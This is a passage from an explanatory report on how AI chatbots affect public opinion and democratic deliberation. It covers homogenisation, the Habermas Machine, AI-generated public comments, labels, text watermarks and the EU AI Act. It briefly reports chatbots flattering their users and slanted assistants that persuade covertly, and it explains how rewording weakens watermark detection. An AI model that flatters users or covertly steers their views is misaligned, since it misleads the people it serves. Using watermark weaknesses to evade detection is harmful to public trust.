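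A slanted writing assistant also has an advantage over the chatbot in Velez and colleagues' stealth experiment, which could try to persuade only when the conversation offered a suitable opportunity. Someone writing to a newspaper about the death penalty has already chosen the subject, so every suggestion can address it.

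## Does reliance on a few models narrow public opinion?

A chatbot can push its users in the same direction even if nobody slanted it on purpose. When millions of people take their arguments from the same few models, the public may end up with fewer distinct arguments, even though each person finds the help useful. Researchers call it homogenisation when people who use the same models become less varied in their views, arguments or wording.

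### Why models give common answers

Learning to predict text doesn't by itself remove minority views. Suppose 60% of the articles in favour of a congestion charge focus on air pollution, and the other 40% focus on buses, road deaths, noise or fairness to people without cars. A model that reproduced these proportions exactly would focus on pollution in 60% of its replies, so users would still often see the other arguments.

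Post-training changes the proportions. Suppose raters prefer a reply about pollution to a reply with a rarer argument 70% of the time. By the formula used earlier for sycophancy, training with strength β = 3 multiplies the odds of the pollution reply by (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7, from 1.5 to about 19, so 95% of replies now lead with pollution.

Real scoring systems seem to score common arguments higher. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays whose main argument also appeared in other essays with essays whose main argument was unique. All six automatic evaluators tested, including reward models trained on human preferences, gave higher scores to the shared argument in most debates (59–75%).

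Some of this narrowing is welcome. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that post-training should also make replies less toxic and more accurate, which reduces their variety. The common answer is often the best one for a single user, such as someone who needs one strong argument for a letter to the council. But if 500 people all send that argument, the council never reads about other concerns, such as road deaths.

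### Better voters, worse majority

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem in 1785 that shows why this could matter for elections. His jury theorem has three conditions:

- Voters choose between two options, one of which is correct.
- Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half.
- Voters judge independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

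The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter (unless *p* is already 1), and its chance approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number of voters *n*, the chance is

**P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)**, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. For 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, it comes to about 98%. On average about 61 of them are right, and only unusually bad luck brings that down to 50.

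Now suppose all 101 voters ask the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, and vote as it suggests. Each voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But all 101 votes now reflect the same judgement, so the majority is also right only 80% of the time and errs about ten times as often as before.

The damage starts well before everyone defers. In the table, some voters follow the chatbot and the rest still judge for themselves.

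| Voters who follow the chatbot | Average voter's chance of being right | Majority's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 101 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 62% | 96% |
| 20 | 64% | 87% |
| 30 | 66% | 81% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

In a very large electorate, the majority is almost always right if fewer than one sixth of voters follow the chatbot. Above one sixth, the majority is wrong whenever the chatbot is, because the 60% of independent voters who choose correctly then make up less than half of the electorate.

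### How well the theorem fits real voters

The 98% figure was never realistic, because voters have always read the same newspapers and listened to the same party leaders. If a town already follows one newspaper that is right 70% of the time, switching to a chatbot that is right 80% of the time makes both individual voters and the majority more likely to be right. The theorem also works in reverse. If a widespread misconception leaves each voter only 40% likely to be right, a majority of 101 will be right about 2% of the time, and following the chatbot would help a great deal.

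Voters also use different models. If they split evenly between three chatbots that are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right 90% of the time, and with five chatbots 94%. Real models probably make related mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), six chatbots supported a policy in roughly 70% of cases when the question described it as already in force, but in only about 34% when it described the same trade-off as a new proposal. Spreading voters across chatbots does little to cancel a bias that all the chatbots share.

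It is also unclear how many people defer to chatbots. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that at most 13% of eligible British voters consulted one in 2024 for information relevant to their vote. That is below the one-sixth threshold, and many of them will not have adopted the chatbot's view. But the threshold depends on how often independent voters are right, and it drops to about 4% if they are right only 52% of the time.

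People may also fail to notice that their sources overlap. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, describe "correlation neglect", the tendency to treat related sources as independent and become overconfident. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about a tax, then hears the same answer from a colleague and reads it in a letter to the local paper. If each source is right 80% of the time and she starts at 50:50, three independent sources would justify odds of 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), or more than 98% confidence. If the colleague and the letter writer both got their answer from the same chatbot, she should be only 80% sure.

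The theorem doesn't apply to questions without a correct answer, such as how much privacy to give up for safety. For those questions, the worry is that people will hear fewer considerations that might matter to them.

### Similar wording or similar beliefs?

Experiments fairly consistently find that AI makes people's work more alike, though the effect is small. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people creating things with AI in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* A conference paper on the meta-analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, puts the average effect at 0.33 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a typical AI-assisted piece resembles the others more than about 63% of unassisted pieces do. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), the effect was stronger in tasks that limited what people could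 write about than in open-ended ones.

Writing with AI often helps individuals but reduces variety across the group. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI-generated ideas improved people's short stories but made the stories more alike. The paper also cites Padmakumar and He, who found that writing with a post-trained model made argumentative essays less varied.

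The design of the tool also matters. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* extended the story experiment by generating 300 plots with ten different AI personas, and found that varied suggestions can keep people's stories varied. A chatbot that gave different users different starting points might therefore avoid much of the loss of variety.

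None of this shows that people come to believe the same things. Sourati and colleagues, also cited in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, examined 880,000 texts and found that LLMs made their style more uniform and less complex but did not change their core content. If two people use a chatbot to polish letters on opposite sides of the abortion debate, the letters will sound more alike but still argue opposite positions.

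Kim and colleagues compared arguments rather than wording. They used 195 debates from a *New York Times* series, with 1,039 essays by invited writers, and asked five leading models the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended maintaining basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued this, while others discussed religious purification or how advertisers had exploited people's social anxieties.

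Asking for variety helped only partly. When Kim and colleagues told each model to make its essays as different as possible, a typical model covered about half of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models covered 98% of the arguments made by several writers, but only 68% of those made by only one writer.

Editors had invited the human writers, presumably in part because they would disagree, so a random group of citizens would probably have produced fewer distinct arguments. The writers could also draw on their own jobs and experiences, while the models had only the question. But these differences don't account for the whole gap. Among essays with the same main argument, 41% of the humans' supporting points were unique, compared with 9% of the models'. When the models received different writers' main arguments, biographies and tone, the models' figure rose only to 18%.

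These results concern what models write, and users can reject a standard argument or add a better one. Evidence on users' opinions is more limited. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment brought opinions closer together, but apparently by raising considerations people had missed. To distinguish this from harmful narrowing, researchers would need to measure both how far apart people's opinions are and how many different reasons people can give for them.

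### Do models lose rare knowledge by learning from themselves?

Homogenisation could build up if new models learn from text that older models wrote. Suppose one in 1,000 of the documents an old model generates describes how a village used to prevent floods, and a developer trains a new model on only 1,000 of those documents. The chance that none of them mentions the method is about 37% (0.999^1000). In that case, neither the new model nor any later model trained only on its output learns the method. A fact that appears in half of all documents is almost certain to survive. Researchers call this loss of rare content "model collapse".

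This argument depends largely on the word "only". If developers keep the original human documents in every training set, each new model can learn about the village again. The loss also slows if people keep publishing their own writing, if developers filter out generated text, or if chatbots look up documents instead of relying on what they learned in training. Using a variety of models helps too, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025).

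Rare knowledge could become harder to find even if no model lost any information. *Narrowing the Horizon* draws on Peterson's idea of "knowledge collapse", in which the range of information available to people narrows over time. Asking a chatbot is easier than going to a library, so fewer people come across information that the chatbot's answers leave out.

So far, the variety of models' answers seems to be growing. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 ways and extracted 70 million claims from the answers. They measured variety as e raised to the power of the entropy, which gives the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. For example, two claims that each appear half the time score 2, while two with a 90–10 split score about 1.4.

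Newer models generally gave more varied answers than older ones, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5 had the highest variety score of any model, at 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 18.7% higher, at 3,110. Letting models consult search results made their answers more varied. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more.

These scores describe what a whole population could encounter. A person who reads one answer or opens two search results sees only a tiny part of it. The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so false claims might account for some of Google's lead.

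The averages also hide an imbalance between languages. Wright and colleagues compared the models' English answers about eight countries with Wikipedia. For five of the countries, the answers reflected the English-language pages significantly more than the local-language ones. Someone who asks in English about an event in one of those five countries will tend to get English speakers' account of it.

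There is some evidence of a feedback loop in which people and models narrow each other's range. *Doom Researching* describes an analysis of real GPT usage data that found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after some new GPT releases. But diversity rose in other periods, and the analysis only partly supports this idea.

### Narrowing the debate before anyone speaks

Abiri and Towfigh argue that reliance on generative AI narrows public debate at an earlier stage than censorship does. Suppose a town is deciding whether to close a small school, and forty residents each ask a chatbot to help them prepare for the public meeting. The chatbot suggests talking about costs, travel times and class sizes. One resident might otherwise have talked about the school's role in keeping a minority language alive, but she uses the chatbot's three polished points instead. Nobody mentions the language at the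 meeting, although everyone is free to do so.

Existing legal protections would not stop a few models from narrowing public opinion, because nobody would be silenced. Free speech law protects people who want to say something, and media regulation applies to editors who choose what to publish. Abiri and Towfigh therefore want the law to address how developers build models, including what text they use for training. They point to research on systems that combine a general model with smaller ones trained on the knowledge and norms of particular communities.

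The findings on missing arguments and on English-language sources make this concern plausible. But the school example assumes that the resident lets the chatbot's list replace her own. She might instead use the chatbot to phrase her point about the language, and another resident who would otherwise have stayed home might speak because he had help. Whether the debate narrows depends on how often each happens, and we can't learn that by counting the arguments in models' essays.

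### Or a remedy for fragmentation?

Some writers see convergence as a benefit. In the March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the public, with all its biases, and that LLMs shift it back. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes Williams's description of LLMs as "a technocratising force".

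As Hvylya summarises the argument, people who post about politics on social media perform for an audience, and algorithms that reward engagement amplify alarming and divisive messages. A chatbot answers politely and in private, tends to follow expert opinion, and can respond to one person's particular doubts. The experiments on conspiracy theories support the last of these claims. The claim that chatbot companies reward accuracy instead of engagement is weaker, given how often chatbots flatter their users.

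John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tested the idea with tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and social beliefs. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, extracted on beSpacific, he reports that all the chatbots tested nudge people away from the most extreme positions. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable". Even if the chatbots lean this way, comparing their conversations with existing survey answers can't show whether users changed their minds and kept their new views.

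Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on personal experience with LLMs. Williams also accepts that experts are sometimes wrong and that a loss of diversity could be dangerous. ChatGPT's slight lean towards the user's own party is also evidence against convergence, because it could pull the two parties' supporters further apart while making each side more uniform.

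Whether convergence helps depends largely on what the chatbot replaces. Expert consensus is a clear improvement for someone who used to get medical news from conspiracy videos, but a single balanced summary may be a loss for someone who used to read two newspapers that disagreed, even if the summary is more accurate than either paper. The effect also depends on what people converge on. Voters who agree on how many crimes were committed last year can still argue about prisons, and will probably argue better. But if they all hear the same three arguments about prisons, fewer people will be able to notice anything the experts behind those arguments have overlooked.

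## Can AI improve democratic deliberation?

A town could use AI in a public meeting to show residents where they agree, raise a concern nobody has mentioned, or condense a thousand letters into two pages. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what the meeting is for, because a poll is quicker if the aim is only to count opinions.

Theorists of deliberative democracy hold that a collective decision is legitimate when citizens have justified their positions to one another as equals before voting. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas adds the demanding condition that "no one capable of making a relevant contribution has been excluded" (quoted in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*).

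The political scientist James Fishkin argues that inclusion, equality and careful thought are hard to achieve together, which he calls a trilemma. An election includes everyone and counts votes equally, but voters don't have to think about the issues or give reasons. An online forum can be open and thoughtful, but organised groups may dominate it. A citizens' assembly gives its members equal standing and time to think, but it typically has only 50 to 200 members, as Enríquez and colleagues note.

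Researchers can turn each of these demands into something measurable.

| Demand | What it asks of a discussion | How a study could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | People justify their positions | Share of contributions that give a reason, and the accuracy of the facts |
| Inclusion | Nobody with something relevant to say is left out | Participants' age, income and region compared with those of everyone affected |
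| Equality | Everyone's contribution counts equally | Speaking time, or the weight of minority views in the final statement |
| Willingness to revise | People change their minds when they hear a better reason | Positions before and after, compared with a control group |

Changes of position are easy to misread. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale after talking to an AI may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to the AI.

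### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiments are by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. At Google DeepMind, they built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, which works with small groups, typically of five people:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and gives their reasons.
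2. An LLM drafts many candidate statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A reward model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the statements that the group will see.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Everyone privately criticises the winner. The system writes revised statements, the group ranks them, and each person chooses between the old winner and the new one.

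The voting rule has to work even when some drafts are nearly identical. Suppose three of the five people want to lower the voting age, and the LLM writes three almost identical statements in favour and one against. If each person voted for one statement, the three supporters might each pick a different version, and the statement against would win with two votes. A rule that compares statements in pairs avoids this, because each version in favour beats the one against by three to two.

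The experiments involved 5,734 British adults and used Chinchilla, an LLM that is now several generations old. To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred to the AI's. Groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs, and the experiment did not include professional mediators. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view. The AI's speed may matter more in practice, since it took seconds and people took several minutes.

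Groups preferred statements that took their critiques into account to ones written without them. The revisions also gave people in the minority more influence. They made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this by subtracting the smaller side's percentage share from the larger side's, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. One person changing sides in a group of five can raise the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to roughly one such change in every five discussions. The score did not rise in groups that read one another's opinions without a mediator. But groups converged similarly when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure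 may matter more than the AI.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly in spring 2023 with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Every group used the machine, so it is unclear how far views would have shifted without it. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small effect.

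The assembly didn't include the expert testimony that such bodies normally hear, and the machine doesn't check facts. If a group's members share a misconception, the machine could therefore produce a well-written statement of it.

### Helping people talk to each other

AI can also help people who are talking to each other directly. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an October 2022 experiment in which 1,574 Americans chatted online about gun laws with someone who disagreed with them. In randomly chosen pairs, one person regularly received three suggestions from GPT-3 for rewording a message. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the third was more polite. People could ignore the suggestions, but they accepted one about two-thirds of the time.

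People whose partner had been shown at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents' views in general, and about 6 points more if the conversation lasted long enough for all four planned rounds of suggestions. These comparisons assume that the suggestions did not affect who kept talking, and only 44% of participants had full-length conversations. As the researchers intended, the assistant did not change views on gun laws. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no lasting effect on respect or anything else they measured.

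Other tools add views missing from a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot widened the range of arguments in discussions about AI in healthcare, even when participants knew it was an AI. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues designed a prototype called CONSIDER, in which one person works through a divisive issue with an AI that presents a coherent opposing view. It aims to help users understand their own values, not to make their views more moderate. Their paper discusses the design and its risks but does not report its effects on users.

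AI is not yet standard on deliberation platforms. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) compared seven prominent platforms and found that four used no AI. One of the other three, BCause, turns a meeting transcript into a map of the arguments so that people can continue the discussion online. Stanford researchers have tried out their own platform with the government of Washington, D.C., according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*.

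None of these experiments or pilots appears to have changed a public decision. A council could test whether such a tool affects its decisions by randomly choosing which consultations use it, promising a written response to every result, and comparing how often its plans change with and without it.

### Does agreement hide conflict?

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, suggest that people may approve of AI-written statements simply because they are vague enough to obscure disagreement. Suppose a group is split over private hospitals, and the AI writes that patients should come first and that private providers have a role where they improve care. Both sides endorse the statement because supporters can read it as permission and opponents as a limit, but they disagree again when someone has to decide whether to sign a contract with a private provider. Lazar and Manuali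 also expect people to be less accommodating when they have something to lose.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record that most members want a policy and also explain why the others fear it, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. The outside judges also found the machine's statements informative, and participants changed their own positions in addition to approving the text. This is reasonable evidence that the statements were not empty, at least in small groups. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, Tessler and others acknowledge that optimising for approval in much larger groups might produce bland statements.

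A more direct test would be to ask people who endorsed a statement which of two specific policies it supports. If each side named its own preferred policy, their agreement would be mostly about wording.

People can reach a precise agreement without understanding each other. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants never spoke to one another. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, because he does not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of deliberation built into the system. Choosing approval as the target means deciding what discussion is for. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues add that some moral conflicts, such as those over abortion, often have no principled middle ground.

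The case for private mediation is that it protects people from social pressure. People can express unpopular views without facing their neighbours' disapproval, and confident speakers can't dominate the discussion. Participants also often reported learning about other people's views. But learning what others think doesn't necessarily lead people to trust them, and people may need that trust to carry out an agreement.

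The gun-law experiment illustrates the problem, because some people felt understood thanks to sentences that GPT-3 had written. But the assistant also made its users more willing to respect their opponents, so its effect went beyond appearances. To measure understanding itself, researchers could ask each person to state the other side's best argument, and then ask the other side whether the statement was accurate.

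How serious the objection is depends on what a group needs. A committee that has to agree on the wording of a report can benefit from a good draft even if its members don't grow closer. A town recovering from a violent dispute may need its residents to meet, and an acceptable text could give officials an excuse not to bring them together.

### Summarising thousands of comments

Public consultations can produce more text than officials can read. LLMs can summarise it cheaply, but Lazar and Manuali cite a 2023 test in which summaries of comments to an American government agency often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. Newer models may do better, but any summary leaves something out, and the most common points are not always the most important.

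Tessler and others propose summarising people's opinions in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Residents could check the AI's statement at each stage, which they couldn't do if it went straight from a thousand opinions to one page.

Rare concerns could still disappear. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 residents know that a planned road would cut off a clinic, and are spread randomly across the tables. If a table's statement includes a point only when at least two people raise it, only three or four of the 100 statements will mention the clinic. If the later stages also require at least two mentions, the clinic has about a 7% chance of appearing in the final statement. A rule that kept every mention of a serious harm, however few people raised it, would avoid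 this, but someone would have to decide what counts as serious.

Human officials also overlook things, but Lazar and Manuali argue that different officials' biases tend to cancel out, while the same model could repeat its bias in every consultation. Officials can also be held to account for a bad summary.

### When AI takes the citizen's place

Consultation responses and letters to politicians are informative partly because they take effort to write. A legislator who gets 500 letters about a school closure can infer that many people care about it. AI weakens that inference by reducing the effort, even without a network of fake personas.

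In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Students wrote half of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the other half. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that response rates differed by 2% overall, and not at all on three of the six issues. This suggests that legislators' offices mostly failed to filter out AI-written emails, even those written by a model that is now very old, though a reply doesn't mean that an email influenced anyone.

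A case in California may have had larger consequences. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality board voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation carried by GovTech found that the comments came from CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that board members cited costs and strain on the electricity grid. The vote was close enough that one or two members could have changed the outcome, but nobody has shown that the comments changed any member's mind.

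It also matters whether the people named on the comments agreed to them. A resident who opposes the rules can ask an AI to word her objection and the comment is still hers, but when a company submits a comment in the name of someone who has never seen it, the board counts a citizen who did not take part. Environmental and health groups have asked officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was fake.

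Opinion surveys are vulnerable in a similar way, because people paid to answer them can have a chatbot answer instead. Suppose the public is evenly split on a policy, and 5% of the answers come from chatbots that all support it. The survey will find 52.5% support on average (0.95 × 50 + 5). Surveying more people won't remove the error if the share of chatbot answers stays the same. Researchers can also use AI openly, by asking a model how people with certain traits would answer, but this only gives them a prediction of those people's opinions.

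Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2026), in *Generative AI voting*, tested how well LLMs can predict people's votes. They gave LLMs information about real voters in three US national elections and in a 2023 vote on local projects in Aarau, Switzerland. The models' choices matched people's well when voters picked a single candidate, but less well when the ballot listed many projects. A conventional prediction model was more accurate than any of the LLMs.

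In the Aarau data, the researchers then removed voters who resembled people likely to abstain. Replacing more than half of them with AI brought the result significantly closer to the original, especially under voting rules that aim to represent voters proportionally. But all these people had voted, and the researchers knew a good deal about them from surveys, so the models might predict real non-voters less well.

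AI can also imitate politicians convincingly. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) showed 948 British adults answers to questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. Some were the panellists' real answers, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the others from only the question and the opening paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article. Participants, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the imitations as more authentic, coherent and relevant than the real answers.

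When people saw a panellist's real answer and the AI imitation side by side, they strongly preferred the imitation for relevance and coherence (0.79 and 0.87 on a scale where 0 means no preference), but only weakly for authenticity (0.28). They rated real answers as less authentic when the researchers attributed them to the wrong panellist, so they weren't simply accepting every answer. The panellists had been speaking live, so their words naturally read less smoothly than an AI's text. They also dodged the question more often than the AI did.

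The imitations did not always match what the panellists thought. The researchers examined 50 pairs of answers that participants had judged to differ in content, and found that the imitation took a different position in 13 of them. They estimate that about 13% of all the imitations would do the same. A voter might therefore find the imitation more convincing than the politician and be misled about what the politician would do. More than 85% of participants wanted any use of AI in public debates to be disclosed.

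### How close should AI come to decisions?

Lazar and Manuali argue against using LLMs in formal decisions. People who lose a vote need a reason to accept the result, and a majority vote gives them one because anyone can understand the rule and check the count. If an LLM decides what the group wants, the losers can't inspect how it reached its answer or be sure that nobody manipulated it. Lazar and Manuali would instead use AI to strengthen informal public discussion, for example by helping citizens find information, translating it or improving what social media shows them.

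This objection applies only partly to the Habermas Machine, because participants rank the final statements themselves under a known rule. But the AI selects those statements using predicted rather than actual rankings. Tessler and others suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them.

Enríquez and colleagues argue for using AI to support deliberation on a large scale. They say it can prompt people to reflect, summarise what they write and moderate their discussions, at little extra cost per person. They agree with Lazar and Manuali that LLMs should be kept away from formal decisions, but the two groups differ mainly on how much the support would help. Lazar and Manuali doubt it would help much, because a shortage of willing citizens limits deliberation more than a shortage of moderators does, and because people compromise more readily face to face.

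Online platforms could include far more people than citizens' assemblies do. In a city of 500,000, an assembly of 100 includes one resident in 5,000, while a platform with 5,000 users includes one in 100. But if the users are volunteers, they may represent the city less well than 100 randomly chosen people would. Participants also still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the main limit on AI mediation and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but people would no longer hear their opponents' reasons or have the chance to change their minds, which is a major purpose of deliberation.

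The boundary between informal discussion and formal decisions is also hard to maintain. If councillors read only an AI's two-page summary of 10,000 comments, the summary is part of their decision, whatever its official status. Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-supported deliberation well. A council can still use some simple checks, such as publishing the comments, letting contributors dispute the summary, and having an official read a random sample. If only 30 of the 10,000 comments mention the clinic, a random sample of 500 has a nearly 80% chance of including at least one.

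## What can laws, labels and developers' rules do?

A council can publish residents' comments and let them dispute an AI's summary, but it has no say over what a chatbot tells them at home. Lawmakers and developers have some say, and they most often turn to labels, on the assumption that people will be more sceptical of a message if they know AI wrote it.

### Does a label weaken an argument?

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 1,601 Americans in 2024. Each participant read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers had corrected any factual errors by hand. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about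 the author.

The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. This is a before-and-after change without a control group, so persuasion may not account for all of it, but the comparison between labels is randomised. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the low end, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the change. The label made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Disbelief in the label can't explain the result, since 95% of those told that an AI had written the message believed that it had.

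However, the label flatteringly described an "expert" model trained in US policy, and a plain "AI-generated" label might put more people off. Even with that description, older participants were about 3 points less persuaded under the AI label than under the human one.

It makes sense that the label did so little, because a reason for paying athletes is as good or bad whoever writes it. A recording, however, is evidence only if the event took place. If viewers learn that AI made a clip of a candidate, they know the candidate may never have said those words. Labels on deepfakes could therefore correct a false belief even if labels on arguments change nothing, though Gallegos and colleagues did not test this. They point out that labels may also help people decide what to read.

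Knowing who is behind a message may matter more than knowing that AI wrote it. In the experiment on economic misconceptions, warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. But in the model of sycophancy, even ideally rational users were sometimes misled after a warning.

### Marks that only a machine can read

A visible label works only if the person posting the text includes it, and a propagandist won't, so developers are building marks into the output itself. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. When several words would fit equally well, a model normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check how often the words match the choices the key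 would produce.

Watermarks can be detected more reliably in longer text, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the writer repeatedly chooses between two equally good words, and that watermarked text always uses the word that matches the key, while other text does so half the time by chance. An unwatermarked paragraph with 20 such choices would match on all of them about once in a million times (1/2²⁰), while a short comment with five would do so once in 32.

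If someone rewords half of the 20-choice paragraph, about 15 choices will still match, but 2% of human-written paragraphs will also have at least 15 matches by chance. A platform that used this threshold on a million human-written comments would wrongly flag about 20,000 of them. In an essay with 200 choices, rewording half would leave about 150 matches, which would almost never happen by chance. Watermarks are therefore weakest on short social media posts, which influence operations produce in bulk. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found in its own tests that editing can weaken its watermark.

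Factual text is also harder to watermark, because the model often has little choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, the only acceptable next word is "Mathematica". This is a problem because the most persuasive chatbots rely on facts.

A watermark can also mislead readers about people who use AI honestly. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that text might trigger the detector even if Claude had only proofread or translated it. Anthropic explained two days later that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to register, but that a translation carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. If a resident wrote to her council in Polish and had Claude translate the letter, the translation would be marked even though all the ideas were hers. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake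 Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's watermark upset many people, but that Google already appeared to be doing something similar with Gemini.

The absence of a watermark also doesn't prove that content was made without AI. Anyone running an open model on their own computer can switch the watermark off, and each company's detector recognises only its own key. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies offering the same open model, each with a separate key, so that a reader would have to consult a hundred detectors to check one post.

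Most readers can't yet use even one service for detecting AI-generated text. Anthropic promised one in August, but on 2 December Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that big technology companies were still struggling to let people check whether their tools had produced a text. Scott Aaronson, who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022, told Byrne he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective tools for the public.

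Anthropic attaches a signed note to the metadata of images and other files, using C2PA, a standard that camera makers also use. The note is reliable while it is attached, but a screenshot of the image doesn't include it.

### What the EU requires

Developers are adding these marks mainly because of the EU's AI Act. In July 2026 an amending law, the AI Omnibus, changed some of the Act's deadlines.

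| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain manipulative techniques (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking the output of systems that were already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for most high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |

Older systems have a four-month grace period for marking their output, according to the law firm Cobalt. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) covers the delay to the rules for high-risk systems. Breaching the transparency duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

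Article 50 imposes three main duties that affect political content. Developers must ensure that chatbots are identified as AI unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that machines can recognise them as AI-generated. People who publish deepfakes, or AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, must disclose that AI made them.

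The last duty has a large exception for text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, notes that an article written entirely by AI can therefore appear without a label. The exception is sensible for a newspaper whose editor checks every line, but it also gives a propaganda site an easy excuse, because outsiders can't see whether anyone there reviewed the text.

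Article 5 goes further and bans some persuasion outright, but only if a case meets all of these conditions:

1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
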